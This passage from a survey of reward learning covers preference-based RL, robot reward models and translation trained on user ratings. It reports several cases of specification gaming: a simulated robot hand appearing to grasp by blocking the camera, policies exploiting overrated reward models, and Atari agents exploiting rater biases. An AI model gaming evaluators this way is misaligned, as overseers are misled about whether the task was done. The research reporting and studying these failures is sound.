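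They also tried having the scripted rater report each clip's exact total reward instead of a preference. Totals carry more information, but on the robot tasks the reward model learned much better from preferences. This is probably because rewards vary widely in size, which makes exact totals hard to fit. Human inconsistency cannot explain the difference, since a program gave both kinds of answer. On Atari, neither kind was consistently better.

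### The hand that only seemed to grasp

Ongoing feedback doesn't help if raters can't see what is wrong. In one experiment, OpenAI tried to teach a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the raters.

A camera image is flat, so everything along one line of sight appears at the same point, and the nearest thing hides the rest. A hand around a ball and a hand floating well in front of the ball can therefore look almost the same. The floating hand looks slightly larger, but raters can't use this unless they know how large it should look. Lining a hand up with an object is also easier than closing the fingers around it, so trial and error is likely to find the fake grasp first.

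OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. OpenAI describes such policies as tricking the evaluators, but this can happen without any intent when the reward depends on how the scene looks from one viewpoint.

### Adding demonstrations

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) started with demonstrations, because comparisons are of little use if the policy never does anything worth comparing. An expert game tester played each of nine games between three and nine times, and the policy first learned to imitate the recordings. It then trained on up to 6,800 comparisons. In some experiments, the researchers generated extra comparisons automatically by pairing clips of the early policy with clips of the expert and assuming the expert's were better.

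The policy made no progress without demonstrations on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, two games that require a lot of exploration. When demonstrations were added, about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation on seven of the nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

The table gives scores for five of the games. Both trained policies started from the expert's demonstrations, and a scripted rater made the comparisons.

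| Game | Expert's average | Trained on comparisons | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues call the results on Pong and Enduro superhuman, meaning only that they were better than those of their expert, who lost at Pong by an average of eight points. On Seaquest, the policy kept shooting enemies and never learned to bring its submarine to the surface. One reason is that comparisons don't record how much better one clip is than another, so the reward model underestimated the value of rescuing divers.

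Human raters did about as well as scripted ones on most games, but clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They made mistakes in 5–10% of comparisons, which did serious harm only on Montezuma's Revenge. On Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted. On Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the policy became passive.

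Similar guidance from raters had worked well on Enduro in 2017. The difference may be that a car can only get closer to overtaking by driving well, whereas a character can avoid death by doing nothing.

Ibarz and colleagues also froze the reward model from a successful run and used it to train a new policy from scratch. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy learned behaviour that the reward model overrated, so its predicted reward rose sharply while its game score collapsed. When the reward model and policy were trained together, the researchers saw only temporary drops in score, because raters could mark down the bad behaviour once it became common. A reward model that worked for training one policy may therefore be unsafe to reuse for another.

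### Getting more from each comparison

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, reduced the number of comparisons with two changes to the 2017 method. The first concerns the start of training, when a policy acts at random and raters have little to choose between. Before asking any questions, PEBBLE trains the policy to seek variety. In each situation **s**, described by numbers such as the robot's joint angles and speeds, the policy earns

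reward = log(distance from **s** to its k-th nearest neighbour among the situations seen so far)

Unfamiliar situations are far from their neighbours and so receive a higher reward. By the time the raters start giving feedback, the policy can produce a wide range of behaviour for them to judge.

The second change lets the policy learn from old experience. Christiano and colleagues had used algorithms that learn only from recent behaviour, because the rewards attached to older behaviour go out of date as the reward model changes. PEBBLE stores all its experience and recalculates the rewards whenever the reward model changes.

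On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE needed 1,400 scripted comparisons to match the same algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method did not match its own algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. PEBBLE also learned a backflip from 50 human comparisons, whereas the 2017 method used 900. In another test, a two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg, but it learned to use both from 200 human comparisons. The authors again made the human comparisons themselves, and they showed the backflip on video without measuring its quality, so the drop from 900 to 50 is only a rough guide to the improvement.

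Simulated robot arms needed far more comparisons. On Meta-World, a set of tasks such as opening a drawer or a window, the researchers used between 2,500 and 50,000 scripted comparisons. At four seconds each, 50,000 would take a person about 56 hours.

### Simulating imperfect raters

A scripted rater never gets tired or presses the wrong key. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created a benchmark with six simulated raters, five of which depart from perfect answers in one way each:

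| Simulated rater | Behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the clips are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a clip |

The myopic rater weights each step 0.9 times as much as the next, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the total weight.

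The researchers tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods often did badly with the two raters that give wrong answers, Mistake and Stochastic. Ties and skipped questions did much less harm. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, they even led to better results than perfect answers to every question, perhaps because a forced choice between two similar clips exaggerates a trivial difference.

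The researchers also tried a correction based on Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random, and found that it hardly helped. But they applied it to the raters' answers instead of the reward model's predictions. Their version doesn't limit the loss from a mistaken answer in the same way, so the original correction might do better.

B-Pref also compared ways of choosing pairs. Choosing by disagreement had made results worse on some tasks in 2017, and Ibarz and colleagues had found it no better than choosing at random. In B-Pref's tests with the four-legged robot, choosing pairs that the reward models were unsure about clearly beat random choice, even though the Equal rater called more of those pairs ties. In the PEBBLE experiments, choosing uncertain pairs made little difference on easier tasks, so careful selection seems worthwhile mainly when the task is hard.

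All six simulated raters base their answers on the true reward. They can simulate carelessness or forgetfulness, but a misleading camera angle cannot affect their answers, so B-Pref does not test for failures like the fake grasp.

### Query efficiency in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, hundreds of comparisons were enough for some tasks on which PEBBLE had used thousands, although most of the evidence comes from scripted raters. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes several methods that followed PEBBLE, including RUNE and QPA. RUNE rewards the policy for visiting situations where the reward models' predictions differ. QPA collects comparisons of behaviour close to what the policy currently does, because comparisons of other behaviour may do little to improve the policy. *RIME* (2024) takes answers from B-Pref's simulated raters and filters out those that are probably wrong.

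*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) chooses pairs of clips that should be easy for people to compare. It selects clips in which the robot arm moves a lot, and pairs those in which the arm moves in different directions. It also encourages the policy to explore places that raters favour but the policy has rarely visited. With 250 to 1,000 comparisons per task, SENIOR succeeded 97% of the time on average across six Meta-World tasks, compared with 53% for PEBBLE. It learned to open a window 90% of the time from 250 comparisons, whereas the PEBBLE researchers had used at least 2,500.

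Ni and colleagues used a scripted rater, for which every pair is equally easy to judge, so their experiments don't show whether people would give better answers to the pairs that the method selects. Accuracy does matter, since performance fell sharply on both tasks where the researchers made 10% of the answers wrong.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also trains a model to predict the effects of the robot's actions, so that the system can plan ahead. The system picks plans with a high expected reward, and adds a bonus where its predictions of the reward, the effects of actions or their long-term value are uncertain. On ten Meta-World tasks, the success rate averaged 76% during training, compared with 61–62% for two earlier methods. Without UBP2's rule for selecting pairs, which favours clips with high but uncertain predicted rewards, the average fell to 69%. Some tasks remain difficult,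 with averages of 36% for sweeping an object into a hole and 30% for using a hammer.

Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, request feedback only when learning stalls or gets worse. On a simulated task of picking up a cube, this matched the success of constant feedback while using about half as much feedback. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, select pairs for comparison in batches so that several raters can work at once.

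Methods that learn from recorded behaviour, without any new practice, use the fewest comparisons. *PAWS* (2026) includes tests with 50 and 500 comparisons, but an already trained policy gives the answers in place of an expert.

*SPEAR* (2026) replaces the human rater with a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. Each question takes computing time and the model sometimes gives no answer, so the system predicts which pairs the model will be able to judge and prioritises those. Unlike a scripted rater, the model has no access to the true reward and must judge by appearances, so a hand held in front of an object might fool it too.

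## Physical robots

A physical robot can't practise faster than real time. The 2017 backflip took about 70 hours of simulated practice. On a real machine, that would mean almost three days of jumping and falling, with someone there to make repairs. Outside a simulator, a program has no direct access to the position of every object, so researchers need cameras, extra sensors or a person to tell whether an attempt succeeded.

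A robot's mistakes waste time even when nothing breaks. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes training a wheeled robot called Nexi, which took a long time to recover its position after a bad action. The paper therefore proposes that trainers also give feedback on what the robot intends to do, so that they can stop a bad action before it starts.

### Live approval

The simplest way to train a robot is to watch it and press a button when it does something good or bad, as in TAMER, the 2009 method mentioned earlier. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) was the first to apply TAMER to a physical robot, Nexi. The robot received only the distance and direction of an object that the trainer could move, and it could turn left, turn right, drive forward or stay still. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another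 for −1. A further button stopped the robot before it hit something.

TAMER learns to predict the trainer's approval and always takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't plan ahead, because it assumes that the trainer has considered the consequences. People need time to react, so TAMER credits each press to whatever the robot was doing between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier. If Nexi switched from turning to driving half a second before the press, each action gets half the credit. To predict approval for an action in a new situation, TAMER averages the approval that action received in the most similar past situations, with less weight on the less similar ones. The number of situations it averages is the square root of the number of examples of that action, so with 25 examples of driving forward, it would average five.

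Knox used the same algorithm to teach Nexi five behaviours, including approaching an object, stopping about two feet from it, and turning from side to side in a "tantrum" when the trainer took it away. Learning to approach the object took 27 minutes of active training.

Most failed sessions had little to do with learning. When the object left the range of the motion-capture cameras, Nexi kept acting on the object's last known position, so its actions made no sense to the trainer judging them. The researchers added an alarm for this. There was also a short delay between Nexi choosing an action and starting to move, so they made each action last at least 1.5 seconds so that the trainer could tell which action to judge. Knox was the only trainer, so the study does not show how well a newcomer would do.

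TAMER assumes that people's approval of an action doesn't depend on how the robot usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing a forbidden area. The dog followed a script. For two rounds it crossed the area, took a detour or took the best route, depending on the participant's group. In the third round every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the first step of that detour +9.8 on average if their dog had previously crossed the area, −18.3 if it had taken the detour, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route.

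The same step therefore received praise when it was an improvement and criticism when it was not. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH around this pattern. It treats feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than what the current policy does on average.

If three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, the middle action has an advantage of +1 while the robot always chooses the worst action, but −1 once it always chooses the best. The advantage of the best action shrinks to zero as the robot adopts it, so the trainer can gradually stop praising it. COACH makes an action more likely after praise and less likely after criticism, and it reaches at least a local optimum if the feedback matches the advantage. The feedback in the dog experiment matches the advantage only roughly. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage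 of zero, yet people marked it down, so they were probably also comparing it with the ideal route.

MacGlashan and colleagues then used COACH to teach five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action from its camera image every 33 milliseconds. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to teach. TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test of TAMER, the trainer praised the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer praised it once more, and it drove forward, because TAMER treated the single +1 for praise as a new, lower estimate of how good staying still was. Under COACH, any praise strengthens the behaviour. However, the trainer was a co-author who used strategies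 that COACH was designed to support, so the comparison favours COACH.

### Choosing what to ask

Live approval needs someone's constant attention. With comparisons, the person can answer one question at a time, and the system can choose questions that will teach it the most. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions* (2017), did this for driving. Their method scores a trajectory with a weighted sum of features, which for a car might include its speed and its distance from other cars. It keeps track of which sets of weights are still plausible. An answer in favour of trajectory A counts against the weights that favour B. The next question is the pair with the largest value of

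min(volume removed if the person picks A, volume removed if the person picks B)

where volume means the total probability of the weights that an answer rules out.

Suppose 1,000 sets of weights are equally likely, and 900 of them favour A. The answer A would rule out only 100, so the question scores 100. A question that splits the sets evenly scores 500, because it rules out half of them whatever the answer. With perfect answers, ten such questions would reduce the 1,000 sets to about one. People make mistakes, so the method lowers the probability of sets that don't fit an answer instead of discarding them.

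*APRIL* had also chosen informative questions in 2012. Sadigh and colleagues went further by constructing both trajectories to be as informative as possible within the physics of the car. In the driving task, this method converged on the right reward faster than asking questions without active selection or choosing from existing trajectories. They also ran a study with real users. Later researchers replaced the weighted sum with a more flexible model and used comparisons to teach a robot arm different people's preferences in a kind of mini-golf.

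The rule ranks questions only by how much their answers would reveal. A physical robot also needs time to perform both movements for each question, and the most informative pair might include a movement that is unsafe to try near people.

### Reward sketching

People can also judge recordings, so they don't need a robot in front of them. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, asked raters to move through a video of a robot arm while drawing a curve between 0 and 1 to show how close the arm was to completing its task. A rater could label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

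Raters agreed about which moments in a video were better but used the scale differently, so the researchers trained the reward model mainly on order. If a rater placed one frame more than 0.2 above another, the model had to score it at least 0.1 higher. The model also had to give high scores to frames that the rater had marked as successful. A 20-second video has 200 frames and so 19,900 pairs, although many contain nearly the same information.

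For the task of lifting a green block, people sketched rewards for 894 recordings. The reward model could then score all of the roughly 37,900 recordings in the dataset, including those of other tasks and of a program that moved the arm at random. The policy trained entirely on these recordings. The table shows how often it succeeded on the real arm.

| Training data | Lift, familiar block | Lift, new object | Stack, familiar block | Stack, new object |
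| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 80% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| No random movements | 80% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Only recordings of this task | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each test used only ten starting positions, so a difference of 10 points may come from a single attempt. The drop in the last row is too large to be due to chance. Cabi and colleagues attribute their success partly to the diversity of the data. The random movements presumably helped by covering situations that a competent operator never gets into.

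The first reward models also gave high scores to some bad behaviour, and the policies exploited this. The researchers called these errors "delusions" and fixed them by sketching recordings of this behaviour and retraining both the reward model and the policy, usually two or three times per task. Ongoing comparisons had corrected such errors in the same way in simulation, but each cycle now required time on a real robot.

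In a separate experiment, people sketched while the robot practised inserting a USB key into a computer. The robot started with 100 demonstrations, and an annotator added about 65 sketches during training. Within eight hours, it succeeded more than 80% of the time. Sketching suits tasks like this, where people can see how far the robot has got. Useful curves are much harder to draw for walking, which repeats the same movements, or for tasks where the right speed matters.

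### Takeovers and corrections

A person can take control of a robot and fix a mistake instead of scoring it. In Cabi and colleagues' system, an operator could take over from the policy at any time and hand control back afterwards. Most of their human-controlled recordings came from such takeovers, and only about 600 were full demonstrations of lifting or stacking.

The timing of a takeover shows the developer where the operator thought the policy was going wrong, and the operator's actions show a way to recover. Ordinary demonstrations often lack examples of recovery, because a skilled operator may never drop a block and have to pick it up again.

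In *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018) had people correct a policy's actions as it carried them out, and used no reward signal. Their method is also called COACH, here short for "Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans", but is a different algorithm. They tested it on a real robot and on two simulated problems, driving a car and balancing a pole, which it learned faster than deep reinforcement learning did.

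Later systems combine takeovers with the robot's own practice. In HIL-SERL (2024), operators intervene during reinforcement learning, and a trained classifier provides the reward by detecting whether the task succeeded. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained π*0.6 in 2025 on demonstrations, operators' corrections and the robot's own attempts.

The main cost is that the operator has to stay with the robot, react quickly and control it well enough to rescue it.

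### Preferences about movement

Comparisons are most useful when several movements complete the task but people prefer some of them. Robot hands trained only to finish a task may twist their fingers around each other or stretch into odd positions. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked five raters which of two videos showed more human-like movement. The researchers collected 1,000 comparisons per round across about 20 simulated tasks, such as opening a bottle.

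Raters took 10 to 20 seconds per comparison, compared with three to five in the 2017 experiments. The researchers showed them whole attempts, because these were short and fragments would have been harder to judge. The policy's new reward was the original task reward plus a bonus for human-likeness. After four rounds, the probability that people would prefer its movements had increased by 22.3%. The researchers also tested policies on real robot hands.

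The reward model takes as input only the hand's joints and commands over about a third of a second, so the researchers could use the same model for every task. But they had to cut each video into many overlapping clips and give every clip the whole video's label. A clumsy attempt may contain graceful movements, which the model would then learn to score lower.

In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write code for the gestures that Pepper, a physical humanoid robot, makes while speaking. In each of five rounds, 50 new raters watched videos of the gestures and scored them from 1 to 5 for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity. After each of the first four rounds, the researchers turned the average ratings into comparisons, fine-tuned the model with DPO, and added a summary of the feedback to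 its prompt.

Ratings improved on all three measures between the first and last rounds. For phrases of encouragement, relevance rose from 2.00 to 2.78, but expressiveness rose by at most 0.32 for any type of phrase. Ratings jumped after the first round of feedback, partly fell back, then recovered. Much of the benefit came from the prompt, while fine-tuning mainly helped relevance and fluidity.

The gestures also became less varied. When raters complained about unnecessary arm movements, the model largely stopped moving the arms. Without the feedback in its prompt, the final fine-tuned model used the same four or five gestures for everything. Raters judged one video at a time, so a safe gesture could score well every time even if a person talking to Pepper would soon find it repetitive.

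### Reward models for many robots

A reward model for one task on one robot is of little use for other tasks or robots, so researchers have begun to train general models that take a video and a written instruction and estimate how well the robot is doing. Successful demonstrations are easy to label because one can assume steady progress, so frame t of a recording with T frames gets a progress label of t/T. These labels require no human judgement, but they are crude because they count pauses as progress. Failed attempts cannot be labelled this way, since a robot that lifts a cup and drops it may have made a lot of progress or none.

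Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, combine progress labels with comparisons so that failed attempts can also be used. Robometer starts from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It learns to predict progress and success from demonstrations, and to predict which of two videos better follows an instruction. The comparisons come from three sources:

- A demonstration beats a failed attempt at the same task, and a recording with a higher progress score beats one with a lower score.
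- A video of the requested task beats a video of a different task.
- A normal video beats a version in which part of the action runs backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

None of this required new human judgements. During training, both videos are cut to the same number of frames, so the model can't use length as a clue.

The dataset contains over a million recordings from 21 types of robot and from people, including simulations and many failures. For testing, the researchers made 976 new recordings at three institutions. They measured how well each model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Their measure was Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total.

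| Model | Kendall's τ | Right order, if no ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer, progress labels only | 0.31 | 66% |
| With comparisons | 0.54 | 77% |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.64 | 82% |
| RoboReward-4B, an earlier model | 0.50 | 75% |

The comparisons barely changed how well Robometer tracked progress in successful videos. They mainly helped it recognise failure, which matters more in reinforcement learning because a robot that is still learning fails most of the time. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, its τ was 0.55, so more than half of its lead comes from the larger dataset.

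The researchers then used Robometer to train π0, a general robot policy, on real robots. On a simple task, π0 initially succeeded 20% of the time. After at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, it succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake. People still had to put the objects back after each attempt.

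Robometer also helped robots learn from recordings. When the recordings mixed good and poor demonstrations, success rates with Robometer were 2.4 times those of the best alternative. When the researchers used it to select useful parts of unlabelled recordings for imitation, the improvement was 4.5 times. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but Robometer did better across quite different uses.

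The model's main weakness is that it relies only on video. A loose grip can look like a firm one until the object slips. The model also samples a limited number of frames, so it may miss an event that matters later in a long task.

*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that scores and comparisons can disagree. The researchers had GPT-5-mini both score and compare robot videos. They also had it judge answers to questions about the videos, so that the reward model would learn to understand the scene as well as score progress. In about 20% of pairs, the video or answer that won the comparison had the lower score. The comparisons agreed better with human experts, so the researchers kept them and changed the scores as little as possible to match.

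For example, four videos have scores of 2, 1, 5 and 3. The comparisons rank them, from worst to best, as the second, fourth, first and third. In that order the scores are 1, 3, 2, 5, so the middle two are the wrong way round. The method replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds up to get 1, 3, 3, 5. The scores no longer contradict the comparisons, although two videos are tied when one should be ahead. Wang and colleagues prove that, before rounding, this brings the scores closer to the true scores if the comparisons are right, but GPT-5-mini's comparisons are sometimes wrong.

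On a test with human labels, the resulting model scored 78.0 out of 100, compared with 67.8 for RoboReward-4B and 78.1 for GPT-5-mini. Most of the gain came from the wider range of training questions, since a model trained on the uncorrected labels scored 77.1. Corrected scores and an extra stage of reinforcement learning had a larger effect on consistency, raising the rate at which the model's scores and comparisons agreed from 64.8% to 71.9%. Wang and colleagues also used the model to improve predicted videos of robot tasks. Judges preferred its results to RoboReward's in about 69% of 68 pairs. They did not use the model to train a physical robot.

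### Giving a reason

A reward model trained on comparisons can also learn the wrong criterion. Suppose a rater wants a robot to pick up the larger of two boxes, and the larger one is red in every video. The model can predict every answer from colour alone. If it does, it will favour the wrong box when the smaller one is red.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers **ψ**, which works as a direction. The reward model turns each video into a list **φ** of the same length and splits it into a part along that direction and a remainder:

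**φ** = [(**φ** · **ψ**) / (**ψ** · **ψ**)] **ψ** + remainder

If **φ** is (3, 4) and **ψ** is (1, 0), the part along the reason is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 4). Training requires the first part to explain the rater's choice. In the stricter of two versions, it also pushes the remainder to add equally to both videos' rewards. The model could still get around this by encoding colour along the direction for size. That is harder when tasks share a reason but differ in colour, so the researchers made the larger cube red in some tasks and blue in others.

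They then swapped the colours and checked whether the reward model still preferred the right video. After training on two tasks, its accuracy at judging which cube to pick up was 82% with reasons and 60% without. When the model worked from camera images, it was 71% with reasons and 17% without, which is far below chance because the model was relying on colour. Training on four tasks brought these figures to 96% and 53%. Reasons didn't help everywhere, and in one test with four tasks they lowered accuracy at judging pulls from 91% to 86%.

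Raters may not need to explain every choice. Accuracy at picking up was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. But all the experiments were in simulation, and a program supplied both the preferences and the reasons. People may leave out part of their reason or be wrong about why they chose something.

### How much robots learn from preferences

Recent work on practical robot tasks makes fairly little use of human comparisons. Liang and colleagues say that earlier general-purpose reward models relied entirely on progress labels from demonstrations or scored recordings. They group π*0.6 with systems that learn to estimate how far the robot is from its goal. Robometer builds its comparisons from existing data, and TrustRoboReward got its comparisons from GPT-5-mini. The case for using vision-language models as raters is therefore largely about cost.

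Demonstrations are the best place to start for most manipulation tasks. A policy trained without them might never do anything worth comparing, as on Montezuma's Revenge. But demonstrations require equipment and skill, and about 15% of those Cabi and colleagues collected ended in failure.

Once a robot can usually do the task, corrections are a better use of an operator's time because they target its remaining mistakes. Success detection then lets the robot practise with less supervision. It works best when the result is easy to check, such as whether a USB key is in the port. If the detector accepts the wrong object, the robot will learn the wrong task as it practises.

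Preferences are worth collecting when people care how a robot completes a task as well as whether it succeeds. Two self-driving cars may both arrive safely and so count as successful, but passengers may find one uncomfortably aggressive and can show this by comparing the rides.

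## Translation trained on user ratings and clicks

A translation service already has people reading its output, whereas a physical robot needs someone nearby to judge its attempts and put the objects back. Each reader sees one translation and can rate it immediately, as Facebook let its users do with one to five stars. The usual alternative is to train on reference translations, which professionals have to write. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) point out that a bilingual person can rate a translation much faster than write one. They hoped that easily collected ratings would help with languages that have few reference translations.

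A rating contains very little information. Three stars don't show which words are wrong or what would have been better. A system with a vocabulary of 50,000 words can produce about 10⁹⁴ different 20-word translations of a sentence, and it learns the score of only one. The term "bandit feedback" comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler sees what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid.

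### Simulated users

Researchers began with simulated ratings. They took sentences that had reference translations, hid the references from the system, and used each translation's BLEU score in place of a user's rating. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) showed that these scores were enough to improve a system, but the method learned too slowly for real users.

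In a follow-up the same year, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, in *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP*, looked for something faster. Their system described each translation by a list of features, such as the translation rules it used, and gave each feature a weight. Translations with a higher weighted sum were more probable. In each round the system drew one translation at random according to these probabilities, received a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1, and changed its weights:

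new weights = old weights − step size × loss × (features of this translation − average features)

A bad translation therefore pushes the weights away from whatever distinguishes it from the average, and a perfect one changes nothing.

The researchers also tried having the system learn from comparisons between two translations. It drew one from its current probabilities and the other from an inverted version of them, so the second was usually one it ranked low. The system corrected its weights only when the simulated user preferred the second translation, which meant it had ranked the two in the wrong order.

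In *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) tested learning from ratings and from comparisons by adapting a French–English system from parliamentary debates to news commentary. The system started with a BLEU score of 26.5 (on the usual 100-point scale), and a system tuned on reference translations of news reached 28.3. Ratings raised the score to 26.7 after 370,000 rounds, and comparisons raised it to 27.3 after 115,000. Each comparison means reading two translations, but 230,000 readings are still far fewer than 370,000. They suggest that comparisons were faster because their updates were less erratic. At the same step size, the variance of the updates was about an eighth of that for ratings. Steadier updates allow larger steps, and the best step size for comparisons was ten times as large. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural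 Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017) extended these methods to neural networks.

The simulated users in these experiments never made mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues distorted the BLEU scores in three ways before their system received them, to see what would happen with more realistic users.

To make ratings coarse, they rounded each score to one of a few evenly spaced values. To make them noisy, they added random errors as large as those of real people, estimated from crowd workers' ratings of 7,200 translations on a scale of 0 to 100. Raters differed most over mediocre translations. The standard deviation was about 13 points for a translation with an average rating of 20, about 33 for an average of 50, and 7 for an average of 90. To skew the ratings, they raised each score to a power ρ. With ρ = 4, a harsh rater turns a score of 0.3 into 0.008, while a generous one with ρ = 0.25 turns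 it into 0.74.

| Distortion | Effect on the improvement from training |
| --- | --- |
| Six or more rating levels | None |
| Only two levels, 0 and 1 | Smaller, but still at least one BLEU point |
| A fifth of human noise | None |
| Human noise | About 30% smaller |
| Most degrees of skew | At most 10% smaller |
| Very harsh ratings (ρ = 4) | Up to 35% smaller |

With undistorted ratings, one pass through the training sentences raised BLEU on unseen talks from 24.9 to 26.8 for German to English, and from 13.7 to 14.6 for Chinese to English. Training on reference translations of the same sentences raised it by 1.5 and 1.2 points, so ratings did about as well. But the system had already seen the references for over 95% of those sentences in its initial training, so the experiment doesn't show how well ratings would work for a language or subject with no references.

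The distortions were also mild in one respect, because simulated users could be harsh or careless but always rated only the translation. Random errors cancel out over many ratings, and rounding or skewing never puts a worse translation ahead of a better one.

### Star ratings on eBay

Real users behaved differently. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) studied eBay's Spanish site, which showed machine translations of English product titles. Users who moved the mouse over a title saw the original and were asked to rate the translation out of five stars. The 148,000 ratings covered 69,412 titles, and more than half of the titles averaged five stars.

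Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again. The correlation between their average ratings and the users' was −0.05, which is effectively zero. Users gave one title, for a packet of bean seeds, an average rating of 1.0, while the experts gave it 4.66.

The experts hardly agreed with one another either. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as just as different as a 1 and a 5, so the experts may have been closer than it suggests. Product titles are also hard to rate, because most are strings of keywords with no grammar. Three other people found it easier to judge whether a user's rating was reasonable, with a kappa of 0.45. They accepted only 42.3% of the 2,000 ratings they checked, mostly high ones.

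eBay had not told users what each number of stars meant. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that some users were rating the product, its photo or their experience of the purchase, and cannot rule out deliberate sabotage. More ratings wouldn't solve this.

The researchers then tried to train a translation model on the star ratings. The ratings were for translations from eBay's existing system, so the new model could not learn from ratings of its own translations. Instead, training made the model more likely to produce recorded translations with above-average ratings and less likely to produce those with below-average ratings.

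| Training | BLEU |
| --- | --- |
| None on product titles | 28.4 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.2 |
| The same ratings, randomly shuffled | 28.2 |
| Imitating translations with five stars | 34.4 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.2 |
| Imitating all rated translations | 34.5 |

Training on real star ratings worked no better than training on shuffled ones. The same algorithm raised BLEU to 30.2 on the same kind of titles when the ratings were simulated from BLEU, so the algorithm was not the cause. Adding a reward model raised the simulated result to 31.1, but with real stars BLEU stayed at 28.4. The reward model's predicted ratings still rose, because it greatly overrated translations with serious errors.

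In the last three rows, imitating five-star translations worked well, but so did imitating translations chosen at random. The new model had never seen product titles, and it improved by copying a system that had experience with them. Without the random selection as a control, the researchers could easily have attributed the six-point gain to the star ratings.

### A reward from search queries

eBay's search engine provided a more useful signal. When someone searched in Spanish, the site translated the query into English, found matching products, and translated their titles back into Spanish. If the user clicked on a title, eBay recorded the query, the original title and its translation.

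Kreutzer and colleagues discarded records where the query was the same in both languages or where more than 90% of the translated query's words were missing from the English title. This left 164,065 records, 15% of the original collection.

In one of them, a user searched for "candado bicicleta", a bicycle lock. The site translated "candado" as "lock", but it translated "lock" in a matching product's title as "cerradura", the kind of lock found on a door, so the title contained only one of the user's two words. The researchers reasoned that people search with the words they would use for the product, so a good translation of the title should contain those words.

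They turned this into a reward for each word of a translation:

reward = 1 if the word is in the query, 0 otherwise

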